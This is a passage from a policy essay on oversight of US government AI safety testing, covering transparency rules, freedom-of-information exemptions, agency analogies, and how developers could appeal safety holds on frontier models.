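| Log contacts with political offices and companies about a model | An aide or an executive lobbies the testers | Officials become guarded or switch to private channels |
| Publish results and reasons by a fixed date | Someone buries or delays an awkward finding | Testers may have to publish before they are sure |
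| Attach dissenting staff views | A manager overrules the people who ran the tests | Companies exploit a dissent even when it is wrong |
| On the same date, send a fuller version to named committees of Congress and cleared reviewers | The public summary misstates the full findings | More people can leak the details |

The choice of tests can greatly change a finding. CAISI (2026) reported that on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen for its V4 model, V4 matched American models released about two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, it matched one released about eight months earlier. CAISI said it had committed to that set before seeing any results. A dated public notice of the chosen tests would let readers confirm such a statement.

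If the test must stay secret, the body can still prove that nobody changed it. Staff put the questions, scoring rules and threshold into a file and run it through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. They publish the string before testing. Nobody can recover the file from the string, but changing one digit of the threshold would produce a different string. A reviewer with a security clearance can later repeat the calculation and see whether the strings match. The body must publish only one string per test, or it could prepare several versions and later reveal the most convenient one.

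The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasters and telephone companies, already requires something like a contact log. People who lobby it about most pending rules must file a public summary of the contact, normally within two business days. An AI body's log could use one line per contact to list the people, the date and the model they discussed. Routine technical messages would need an exemption, or the log would fill with useless entries.

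A log would also show which companies the government consults. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and various smaller companies reviewed the government's draft testing framework on August 4. A source quoted in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) said only a handful of companies were in the room. Smaller and open-source developers worried that the rules would entrench their larger competitors.

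Short publication deadlines are practical. The Center and its British counterpart published their assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 a week after the model's release, labeled it preliminary and updated it in August. Missing a deadline should also carry a penalty, since otherwise an official who wants to hide a finding can let the deadline pass. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests that a missed report should trigger a notice to Congress or an inspector general, and that repeated failures should make the program expire unless Congress renews it.

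Publishing staff dissents would also require a law against retaliation, because in a small office colleagues could easily guess who wrote an unsigned one.

The fuller version for Congress matters because a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies gave Congress a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programs and published a shorter version days later. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public version had dropped many of the caveats and had not named the agencies that disagreed. Members of Congress could have compared the two versions before voting on the war, but few read the full estimate, and secrecy rules limited what those who did could say. Cleared technical reviewers would help because their job would include reading the full report.

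### Good reasons for secrecy

An attacker can learn how to repeat an attack from a detailed test record, but usually not from a score. The joint report on Kimi K3 disclosed that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, but the report gave no instructions for the attack. It also disclosed that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from trying to write attack code. Disclosing that weakness could point criminals toward a useful tool, although anyone with access to the model could have discovered it by trying.

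A safety body has a stronger reason for secrecy when a developer has not yet fixed a weakness in a safeguard. Security researchers often give software companies 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. A safety body could do the same, provided the law set a maximum delay.

Tests also lose value once developers can train models on the questions. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticizes the order's secrecy but accepts that a classified test stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. The body could keep current questions secret, publish them when it retires the test, and disclose from the start which abilities it examines. De Mooy points to export controls, where the government has for decades published thresholds, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified. But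 an AI model's abilities are harder to reduce to one number, and a developer might deliberately stop just below a public threshold.

A report on an unreleased model could also reveal trade secrets, such as its launch date or how its developer built it. If companies fear this, they may stop volunteering models, leaving the body with nothing to report. This is a strong argument against a sweeping publication rule for a voluntary program. The argument is weak where the law compels companies to take part. A voluntary agreement could list in advance what the body will publish, such as the date, the scores and the outcome. The company could then have a few days to point out trade secrets, but no right to edit the findings.

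A Semafor columnist thought the secrecy around the framework was less sinister than it looked, because AI testing is so immature that the government has little to hide yet. That may be true, but outside researchers could help improve the tests if they were allowed to see them.

### What freedom-of-information law leaves out

The Freedom of Information Act lets people sue a federal agency that refuses their request for records, but four of the act's nine exemptions closely fit AI testing.

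| Exemption | What an agency may withhold | Likely use in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information about defense or foreign policy | The NSA's test and its threshold |
| 3 | Information that another statute protects | Almost anything about the NSA's activities |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information from a company | Model designs and launch plans |
| 5 | Internal advice and drafts, generally for up to 25 years | Earlier versions of a test report |

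Under Exemption 3, a 1959 law lets the NSA withhold even unclassified information about its activities. President Trump gave the NSA a central role in the new test, which made the results harder to obtain than they would have been at the Center.

The Supreme Court widened Exemption 4 in 2019. Companies previously had to show that disclosure would probably cause them substantial competitive harm. Now they need only show that they customarily keep the information private, at least when the government has promised confidentiality, as Executive Order 14409 envisages. A score that government testers produced is less clearly exempt, because the exemption covers information obtained from someone outside the government.

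Exemption 5 causes the most difficulty for anyone looking for political interference. Its purpose is sensible, since staff give franker advice when they do not expect it to be published. But it often protects early drafts, and comparing an early draft with the final report is the easiest way to see what a superior changed. The safety body could solve this by sending the testers' first complete version to the cleared reviewers before anyone outside the testing team comments on it.

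The order does not change the Freedom of Information Act, so agencies must still release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Hickok therefore slightly overstates the problem in writing that the order leaves no way to learn the criteria or results through requests under the act. In practice, though, a request about the classified test would probably yield little.

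Officials can also classify a document because it embarrasses them. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, forbids this, but outsiders have trouble proving a violation without reading the document. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, killing nine people. When three widows sued, the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. A victim's daughter found the declassified report in 2000. It described an engine fire and poor maintenance, and contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. A federal appeals court still declined to reopen the case in 2005, reasoning that details of how the bomber worked might once have been sensitive.

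### The Federation of American Scientists' plan

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes the full text of its October plan to have research centers under Pentagon contract run the tests. A developer would give its model directly to a center, which would test it on isolated computers and keep complete logs. The center would then report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. The NSA director would still make the final decision. The plan copies a federal program for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors do the testing and agency officials decide.

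Mingyan Liu, who wrote the memo, estimates that this would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards. The estimate assumes 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first. Even the lowest figure is twice the Center's regular budget. Liu passes over the Center partly because it lacks the staff to complete that many reviews within 30 days.

In the other half of the plan, NIST would publish criteria for selecting "trusted partners", the organizations with early access to new models. De Mooy puts the number of partners at roughly 100. NIST would invite comments on the criteria before publishing them. An applicant would have to show a role in protecting critical infrastructure, good security, a public benefit that matches its commercial advantage, and a willingness to log its use of the model. A business relationship with the developer could not be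 the basis for selection. Drafting the criteria would cost about $2.5 million.

The plan's main strength over the five-step procedure is that people outside the deciding office would produce the evidence. If the NSA director overrode a center's result, an investigator with clearance could find the original report. But the plan leaves thresholds and results classified, sets no publication date, and includes no contact log or reports to Congress. The centers also depend on the Pentagon and are, in the memo's words, "not perfectly insulated". Congress could combine the two approaches by having the centers run the tests and requiring the NSA to publish each three-way result, along with any decision to override it, on a set date.

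### The transportation board's accident dockets

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious accidents. Like a testing body, it establishes facts and makes recommendations but cannot order a company to do anything. According to NTSB's *Media Resources*, the preliminary report comes out about a month after an accident and contains only facts. The final report gives the board's finding on the probable cause.

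In between, the NTSB usually opens a public docket, an online file of the evidence. In March 2024, it released more than 1,900 pages on a midair collision at a Dallas airshow while the investigation was still running (NTSB, 2024). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public docket* also requires the file to include any findings proposed by the companies involved, their petitions for reconsideration and the board's rulings on them. A politician who wanted the board to blame someone else would have to argue against evidence that anyone could read.

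Companies cooperate with the NTSB even though it publishes so much. Manufacturers and airlines can join an investigation as "parties" and contribute technical knowledge, but they must leave public statements about it to the board. Federal law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies risk less by being candid. The law lets the NTSB disclose trade secrets to protect health and safety, but normally requires it to notify the company first and let it comment. Congress could copy both rules for AI testing.

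The timetable would need to be much shorter than in the Dallas case, where the docket opened 16 months after the collision. AI testers may also discover a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet, whereas accident investigators study something that has already happened.

In 2026 the NTSB discovered that people had used AI to reconstruct approximate cockpit audio from sound-frequency images in its public files, including those on UPS flight 2976, which crashed in Louisville in 2025. Federal law forbids the board to release cockpit recordings, so it took its entire docket system offline, according to its *Docket Status* page. By May 30 it had restored most dockets but was still reviewing 41, according to NPR's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026). An AI safety body should expect similar surprises from the raw data it publishes. It would be safer to publish scores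 and short explanations instead of full test logs, and to plan how to withdraw one file without closing the whole archive.

### The CDC's weekly reports in 2020

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes new findings on disease in its *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some of these findings contradicted the White House's optimism. The Associated Press (2020), citing unnamed officials, reported that two political appointees without public health experience arrived at the CDC's Atlanta headquarters in June 2020. One soon became acting chief of staff. Meanwhile, the communications office of the CDC's parent department, under Michael Caputo, was trying to gain control of the bulletin.

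In August, Paul Alexander, an adviser to Caputo, emailed the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, and others to complain that the agency was writing "hit pieces on the administration". He demanded to read and approve every report before it went out. The bulletin's editor, Charlotte Kent, told congressional investigators that she was instructed to delete the email and understood that the instruction came from Redfield. Redfield said he had told staff to ignore Alexander's comments.

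The investigators, who worked for a Democratic-controlled House subcommittee, reported in October 2022 that appointees had tried to change, delay, block or rebut 18 of the weekly reports and one health alert, with some success. For example, the CDC briefly held back a report on an outbreak at a Georgia summer camp until after Redfield testified to Congress. In 2020, the department had replied to Kent's account by saying she had also denied any political interference in the bulletin's editorial process. Both may be accurate, since officials can delay a report without changing its science.

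A fixed publication date would have made that delay obvious, and a contact log would have recorded Alexander's demand without anyone having to leak it. The case also suggests that politicians who honestly think a report is misleading should be free to publish a signed reply next to it, but not to edit it. The CDC had long experience and a respected journal to help it resist, but a young AI testing unit would depend much more on written rules.

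### Who enforces scientific integrity

Most federal science agencies have scientific-integrity policies, which generally forbid officials from suppressing or altering research for political reasons. President Obama called for such policies in 2009. President Biden strengthened them in 2021 and had agencies put senior career employees in charge of them.

In May 2025 President Trump replaced Biden's approach with the order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, whose text appears in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025). It opens by citing a fall in public confidence in scientists. It calls for research that is reproducible, open about its errors and uncertainties, and subject to unbiased peer review. Agencies must publish the data behind influential findings, except where law, national security or business confidentiality prevents it, and must allow for dissenting views. As written, the order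 supports much of the five-step procedure.

The dispute is mainly about enforcement. Each agency head must choose a senior political appointee to handle alleged violations, and that person can have findings corrected and refer staff for discipline. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter against the order, fearing that appointees would label unwelcome results as violations. Supporters of the order answer that the standards are ordinary good practice and that career officials may protect their colleagues. The order cites the CDC's guidance on reopening schools under Biden, which included edits from a teachers' union.

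The union's role is a fair example of outside influence, but it does not show that an appointee should police such influence. The people accused of interfering in the 2020 case were themselves appointees. A complaint that someone had softened an AI test result would go to an appointee in the Commerce Department, which promotes the industry. Congress could instead send complaints about political officials to an inspector general or an outside scientific panel, and leave ordinary errors to the appointee.

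The halt to the Center's reports is hard to reconcile with the order's transparency requirement. The national security exception might justify the halt, but under the order, the administration that imposed it also decides whether the exception applies.

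## Appealing a safety decision

A developer that disputes a hold needs an answer while its model is still worth releasing. Executive Order 14409 gives developers no right of appeal. Banks, drug makers and people who live near nuclear plants can contest a US regulator's decision through established procedures. Congress could base an appeals process for AI developers largely on those procedures if it made them much faster.

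### Notice, reasons and evidence

The leading US case on what the government must tell a company when it acts on security grounds involved Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners. In 2012 Ralls bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near a Navy installation. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that screens foreign purchases, stopped construction with temporary orders. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the projects, and Ralls never saw the evidence behind either decision.

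In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014), the D.C. Circuit ruled that it could not review the president's judgment that Ralls's purchase threatened national security, but could review the procedure that led to it. The court held that due process entitled Ralls to see the unclassified evidence and rebut it before the president decided. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Anthropic's Pentagon case in 2026, wrote the opinion. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the government then gave Ralls a large volume of unclassified documents and claimed executive privilege over parts of only two. The government could presumably have shared most of them in 2012 without endangering anyone.

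The ruling does not cover classified evidence, and Ralls already owned the wind farms when the government intervened. A developer whose model is on sale has a similar property interest, but one still waiting for permission to launch might not. Congress should give both developers the same rights by statute.

When a safety body should notify a developer of a hold depends on whether people are already using the model. If they aren't, the body can give a week's warning, as long as the developer is barred from launching in the meantime, and the two may fix the problem without a hold. If the model is already in use, a week's warning would leave the danger in place, so the notice should arrive with the hold. Either way, the notice should name the official responsible, the law that official relies on and the date the hold ends.

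Requiring full written reasons on the first day would slow the response to a real emergency. The body could give one page of reasons at once and the full reasons within three days. After that, the law should stop officials from adding new grounds unless they start a new hold. Courts have applied a similar rule to agencies since *SEC v. Chenery* in 1943. They judge a decision by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, and ignore better ones that its lawyers thought of later.

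To answer the case against it, the developer needs the test questions, its model's responses and the scoring. To prove unequal treatment, it also needs its rivals' results. Those may contain trade secrets, so the body could show them to an appeal panel instead of the developer. Britain has a partial solution for classified evidence in some security cases, where a lawyer with clearance, called a "special advocate", sees the evidence and argues against it on behalf of the person who can't see it. The advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person afterwards, so can't ask whether an allegation has an innocent explanation. A cleared engineer from the developer would often be more useful, because many disputes will be about how the model works.

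The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, gives a bank 60 days to contest an examiner's finding. That would be far too long during a hold. A statute could give the developer seven days and let it answer sooner or ask for more time.

### Whether the hold continues during the appeal

Most regulators have someone decide case by case whether a hold stays in force during an appeal. Always keeping the hold would make a developer with a safe model lose sales until the appeal ends, while always suspending it would let a developer release a dangerous model just by filing an appeal.

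The FDIC's *Guidelines for Appeals of Material Supervisory Determinations* let a bank ask for a stay, which suspends the decision during the appeal. The director of the division that made the decision rules on the request after weighing the harm of granting a stay against the harm of denying it. One commenter wanted the FDIC's independent appeals office to rule on stays, but the agency replied that this was a matter of supervisory judgment. The commenter has the better argument for holds on AI developers, because a stay may matter more to a developer than the final ruling, and the official who imposed the hold is in a poor position to judge whether to suspend it.

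Anthropic's draft bill would involve a court from the start. A judge in Washington could halt a model only for an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). These limits would make it hard for a minister to punish a company on a whim. But the government would have to persuade a judge with no training in AI before it could act, perhaps while an attack was under way.

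Congress could combine the two approaches by letting an official acting alone impose a hold for 14 days and requiring a judge or an independent panel to approve anything longer. Federal courts already have a similar limit for emergency orders, which generally expire after 14 days if the judge issued them without hearing the other side.

### A second look inside the agency

Asking the same agency to reconsider is the cheapest kind of appeal, and it works best for plain mistakes, such as a test run on the wrong version of a model. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *CDER Formal Dispute Resolution* explains that a company can appeal a decision to the supervisor of the employee who made it, and then to the next supervisor up. The agency aims to answer most drug appeals within 30 days at each level.

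Companies seldom win FDA drug appeals outright. The agency's drug center granted 23 of the 140 appeals it reviewed from 2003 to 2014, or 16%. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported a lower rate for fiscal years 2011 to 2014, when the center granted five appeals and denied 55. These figures alone can't show whether most appeals failed because the original decisions were good, the appeals were weak or supervisors disliked overruling their staff.

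The FDA's counts of appeals granted and denied also understate how often an appeal helps. Torrente and Kaur (2018), in *Formal Dispute Resolution*, describe a company whose drug the reviewers would not approve without another trial. The FDA formally denied the appeal but sent the existing data to an outside advisory committee. The committee voted in favor, and the FDA approved the drug without a new trial. By their count, seven of the nine products Torrente and Kaur handled from 2015 to 2018 got a better path to approval, although the FDA would have recorded three appeals as granted and nine as denied. Both are lawyers who represent companies in these appeals and turn away hopeless cases, so their record doesn't show how the average appeal turns out.

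An AI safety body could copy the FDA's speed and its use of outside advisers. Relying on supervisors to decide appeals would be riskier, because a supervisor, or someone above her, may have pressed for the hold being appealed.

### A separate expert panel

Bank law requires a more independent reviewer. Since 1994, Congress has required the FDIC and other bank regulators to let banks appeal to someone who does not report, directly or indirectly, to the official who made the decision. The regulators must also protect banks from retaliation for appealing.

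For most of that time the FDIC's final reviewers were members of its own board and other senior officials. The agency created an independent office in January 2021 and abolished it in May 2022, after a change of leadership and before the office had considered any appeals. Orrick's *FDIC announces Office of Supervisory Appeals is operational* (2026) reported that a replacement office opened on August 4 with three reviewing officials. FDIC chairman Travis Hill wanted an "independent, apolitical, and consistent" process (Hill (2026), in *Guidelines to Establish the Office of Supervisory Appeals*). But the office again operates under guidelines that the next board can rewrite, so Congress should write an AI appeal panel into the statute.

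Several of the FDIC's rules for the panel are worth copying. Reviewers serve fixed terms and can't be current FDIC employees. At least one of the three must have supervised or examined banks, and at least one must have worked in the industry. The panel judges the case without deferring to either side, although the bank has to prove its case. If the panel and the supervisory staff discuss the substance of an appeal privately, the bank must receive a written account. The FDIC also publishes decisions with the bank's identity removed, but this wouldn't keep an AI developer anonymous, because anyone could guess which of half a dozen developers had appealed.

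Two of the rules would work badly for AI. The panel may not consider anything a bank does after the finding to correct a problem, but an AI developer might fix a faulty safeguard in two days and deserve a prompt release. The guidelines also bar this kind of appeal from covering the facts behind the most urgent cases, such as enforcement actions over unsafe practices, and almost every hold would count as urgent.

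The NRC uses licensing boards, which combine legal and technical expertise. NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) describes them as independent bodies established by statute that can concentrate on hearing cases. The boards have been slow, but under the final rule of October 2026, hearings will start soon after a board accepts an objection, rather than after the staff finish their review. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reported that most cases should now take about a year, whereas earlier ones often took several.

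| | FDIC bank appeals | NRC contested hearings | FDA drug disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A division director, then three outside reviewers | A licensing board | The original official's supervisors |
| Who can start one | The bank | The applicant or affected members of the public | The drug's sponsor |
| Time for decisions | Up to 180 days for both stages | About a year, or six months for the simplest | Usually 30 days at each level |
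| Success rate | No results yet from the new office | No comparable figure | 16% granted, 2003 to 2014 |

A panel can't make final decisions unless its members hold high enough office. The Commerce Secretary appoints patent judges, who could once cancel a patent without review by any official the president had appointed with the Senate's consent. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that inferior officers may not hold such unreviewable power. It fixed the problem by letting the director of the Patent Office, a presidential appointee, review the judges' rulings.

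The same reasoning would apply to a panel that could lift a hold over the government's objection. Congress could make the panelists principal officers, but under *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably then dismiss them at will. It would be more practical to let one Senate-confirmed official overrule the panel. The law could give that official three days to act and require public reasons based on the evidence the panel saw. If the official did nothing, the panel's ruling would stand. This allows political influence at the last step, but the official would have to contradict named experts in public. Courts might object if Congress also made the panel's factual findings binding.

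### Review under the Administrative Procedure Act

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets people harmed by a federal agency's action ask a court to set it aside. The action normally has to be final. A hold would be final, but under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a test score would be final only if it had legal consequences, such as duties that a law attached to it.

The judge then asks whether the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious", not whether it was right. In 1983 the Supreme Court used this test against the Reagan administration, which had scrapped a rule on air bags and automatic seat belts without considering whether to require air bags alone. An agency fails if it ignores an important part of the problem, relies on factors Congress did not want it to consider, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. It also fails if it treats two similar cases differently and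 can't explain why, which makes this the most useful legal test for political bias.

Judges defer more to agencies on technical questions. In another 1983 case, the NRC had assumed that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption and said a court should be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. AI testers routinely make such predictions. Judges also hesitate to question claims about national security, so a hold based on a secret test of cyber capabilities would get deference on both grounds.

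Courts' deference to agencies has limits when the stated reason is false. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. Documents showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure and had looked for an agency to request it. The Supreme Court called the explanation "contrived" in 2019 and sent the decision back. But the challengers had unusual access to internal documents and testimony. Courts normally look only at the file the agency compiles, so a safety body that logs its political contacts would add useful evidence to that file.

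A developer that wins its appeal may not get much relief. A court usually returns the decision to the agency, which can impose the same hold again with better reasons. The Act does not provide money damages, so the developer can't recover the sales it lost. Its best hope is an early order suspending the hold. A judge deciding whether to grant one considers whether the developer will probably win, whether it faces harm that can't be repaired later, and how the order would affect others and the public. Anthropic won a temporary order against the Pentagon's measures within weeks, but waited until late August for a final ruling.

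### Decisions that courts may never review

A voluntary review can end without a decision that the developer can appeal. If the developer postpones a launch after a bad score, a court will probably treat the delay as the developer's own business choice. The developer also can't easily show that officials broke their own rules. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders can't tell which models the administration's framework covers, because the administration has not published it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued to obtain information about the framework, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

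Informal requests are even harder to challenge. In early December 2026 the New York Times, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The agency reportedly also wanted to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but could not establish whether every lab complied. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" out of public view. The NSA disputes the reports and denies that it is slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

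If the request happened, there were good reasons for it. The companies had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, and officials feared that China could steal the work. VandeHei called the response "smart, proactive thinking". A quiet conversation is also faster than any legal procedure. But a lab that agrees to pause has no order to appeal, and a lab that refuses has not yet suffered a harm it could sue over. If one lab pauses and its rival doesn't, outsiders can't tell whether the government treated them alike.

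The First Amendment offers some protection. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent distributors notices about "objectionable" books, and police visits usually followed. The Supreme Court treated the notices as coercion despite their polite wording. In 2024 it unanimously reaffirmed that officials may not use threats to suppress speech. A lab would still have to prove a threat and be willing to publicly fight the agency that reviews its models. A simpler remedy would be a law requiring officials to put any request to delay research or a release in writing, with a copy to the appeal panel and the intelligence committees of Congress. The request could lapse after 14 days unless the government issued a formal order.

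The Act does not cover decisions the president makes personally. After the 1990 census, Massachusetts lost a seat in the House of Representatives because of how the Commerce Department had counted federal employees overseas. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the department's count was not final, because the president still had to send the figures to Congress, and that the president is not an "agency" under the Act. Two years later, in *Dalton v. Specter*, Senator Arlen Specter and others tried to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. The Court refused to review whether the president had relied on a flawed procedure when he approved the closure, because the statute left the choice to him.

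A law that lets the president impose holds would therefore remove most court review, even if experts had done all the work. Congress should give the power to a named official instead. Companies can still bring constitutional claims against presidential decisions, as Ralls did. They can also sometimes sue the subordinate who carries out the decision, as steel companies did in 1952 when they sued President Truman's Commerce Secretary and won.

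The June 2026 hold on Anthropic's models avoided the Act in a different way. It was an export control, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's export controls from the normal provisions on court review. Anthropic could have argued that the department had violated the Constitution or gone entirely beyond its powers, but not that the decision was arbitrary. As long as this exemption applies, an administration that wants to avoid scrutiny can use an export control instead of whatever procedure Congress designs for holds. A new law should give every hold imposed for safety reasons the same appeal, whichever power the government uses.

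### When a safety body clears a dangerous model

People whom a wrongly released model might harm have much weaker rights than its developer. To have standing to sue in federal court, they must show that they have a concrete injury of their own that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused it, and that a court order would help. A developer under a hold meets these conditions immediately. Someone who fears that criminals will use a model to attack a hospital usually can't say which hospital, when, or whether she will be a patient there.

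The Supreme Court applied these rules strictly in 2024, when it unanimously rejected a lawsuit by doctors who objected to the FDA easing access to an abortion drug. The doctors did not prescribe the drug, and the Court would not let them sue over its possible effects on other people. Courts have occasionally accepted a statistical risk as grounds to sue. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide after an expert estimated that two to four of the group's nearly 500,000 members would get skin cancer as a result. Nobody can yet calculate how many of a group's members a frontier model would harm.

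An agency's failure to act is also harder to challenge than its actions. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the FDA had refused death row prisoners' request to act against the drugs used for lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's choice not to enforce the law. So if a safety body can only impose holds, its failure to impose one is probably beyond review. Requiring it to approve each model would give people a decision they could contest.

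Rival developers can often show standing, because losing customers is a concrete injury. They may therefore be the people best able to challenge a careless clearance, though their motive is commercial.

The NRC's own hearings are more open. People who live within about 50 miles of a proposed reactor can usually qualify to contest its license, though they must also raise a specific and supported objection. AI has no equivalent of the 50-mile rule. Congress has also long required a hearing on a new reactor even if nobody objects. That hearing used to come near the end, when commissioners checked whether the staff's review was adequate. In 2026 the NRC moved it to the beginning, arguing that public input is most informative then. TMIA, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety, objects in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing* that the hearing now takes place before there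 is any safety review to check.

Constitutional standing rules bind courts, not agencies, so Congress could open the internal appeal to more people, such as a state attorney general, a public advocate inside the safety body, or testers who disagreed with a clearance. The expert panel hearing the appeal could then recommend a hold or order new tests. To stop rivals from petitioning just to delay a release, the law could require new evidence and specify that a petition does not by itself postpone the release. Similarly, under the NRC's proposed rule, a late objection would not count as pending until a board found good cause for its lateness.

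Letting both sides appeal also changes the risks officials face. If only developers can appeal, officials risk a public reversal when they impose a hold, but they risk nothing by clearing a dangerous model until something goes wrong.

### A 60-day hold, day by day

Suppose a law allows holds of up to 60 days, and a safety body imposes one on a new model the day it launches. This hypothetical timetable fits every step into those 60 days.

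| Day | Step | Days of the hold left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The body imposes the hold and sends notice with one page of reasons | 60 |
| 3 | It completes its reasons and hands over the evidence | 57 |
| 10 | The developer answers | 50 |
| 14 | An official who took no part in the first decision confirms, narrows or lifts the hold | 46 |
| 16 | The developer appeals to the expert panel and asks for a stay | 44 |
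| 18 | The panel rules on the stay | 42 |
| 25 | Outside testers finish repeating the disputed tests | 35 |
| 27 | The panel hears both sides | 33 |
| 30 | The panel rules | 30 |
| 33 | Deadline for a Senate-confirmed official to overrule the panel | 27 |
| 34 | The developer sues and asks for an emergency order | 26 |
| 45 | A judge rules on the emergency order | 15 |
| 60 | The hold expires | 0 |

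If the delay costs the developer $5 million a day, the whole hold costs $300 million. Lifting it on day 14 saves $230 million, a panel ruling that lifts it on day 33 saves $135 million, and an emergency order on day 45 saves $75 million. These figures assume that each day of delay costs the same. If a competitor launches a similar model on day 20, most of the loss has already happened by the time the panel rules.

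None of the slower procedures would help. The FDIC's two stages can take 180 days. The law firm Pillsbury noted that under the NRC's proposed schedule, just deciding whether to admit an objection to a license transfer could take until day 77. Ralls waited almost 22 months after the president's order for the appeals court to rule.

Even this timetable would have been too slow for Anthropic, because the June hold ended after 18 days, before the panel would have met. For short holds, the quick reconsideration on day 14 matters more than the later steps. Once a hold has ended, a court may dismiss the case as moot because there is nothing left to decide. In Ralls' case, the D.C. Circuit made an exception for CFIUS's temporary orders because they were too short-lived for a court to review in time and likely to recur. A frontier developer could make the same argument, and a late ruling in its favor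 might at least deter another unjustified hold.

The body and the panel still have to decide whether to keep the hold in force during the appeal. Let p be the probability that the model is as dangerous as the body fears. Let C be the cost of keeping a safe model off the market until day 33, and H the harm that a dangerous one would do in that time. Keeping the hold costs (1 − p) × C on average, and suspending it costs p × H. The hold should therefore stay in force if

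p > C / (C + H)

At $5 million a day, C is $165 million. If H is $1 billion, the hold is justified when the probability of danger exceeds about 14%. That threshold falls to 1.6% if H is $10 billion and rises to 62% if H is only $100 million. The calculation leaves out customers' losses, which could be large if hospitals or security teams were relying on the model. Including them would raise all three thresholds.

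An official who wants to stop a particular company could use this formula to justify almost any hold by imagining a large enough disaster. Elected leaders should therefore decide in advance how much weight to give each kind of harm, and the testers should estimate the probability without knowing how high it must be to support a hold.

The panel should also consider whether a mistake can be undone. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them and no later order will bring them back. A hold on such a release should normally last through the appeal. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can switch it off, so the panel could let existing customers use it under close monitoring during the appeal.

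## Checks outside the president's control

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss anyone in the executive branch who has the power to hold back a model, but can't dismiss an employee of Congress, a private tester, a state attorney general or a British civil servant. These people could test the same models as a federal regulator and object publicly when its findings look wrong, though they couldn't replace it.

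### A testing office for Congress

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. The president appoints its head, the Comptroller General, to a 15-year term with the Senate's consent, but only Congress can remove the Comptroller General. A similar office for AI could test public models and any that developers volunteered. Staff with security clearances could also repeat the Center's tests and tell Congress if they got different results.

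The office could not impose a hold, because of *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). A 1985 law had set yearly limits on the federal deficit. If the deficit was going to exceed the limit, the Comptroller General calculated how much to cut from each program, and the president had to order exactly those cuts. The Supreme Court struck this arrangement down because Congress may not carry out the laws it writes. The Court treated the Comptroller General as an agent of Congress because Congress could remove him, even though it had never removed a Comptroller General.

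A law banning the release of any model that failed the congressional office's test would have the same flaw, because the score would bind the Commerce Secretary just as the budget figures bound President Reagan. Congress could instead require the regulator to answer each report publicly within, say, five days and then make its own decision. This would keep the office within the limits of *Buckley v. Valeo*. Agencies already have to respond in writing to the GAO's recommendations, though they get 180 days.

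The office might struggle to obtain evidence that the president wanted to withhold. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed the GAO's lawsuit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, ruling that the Comptroller General had no standing to sue.

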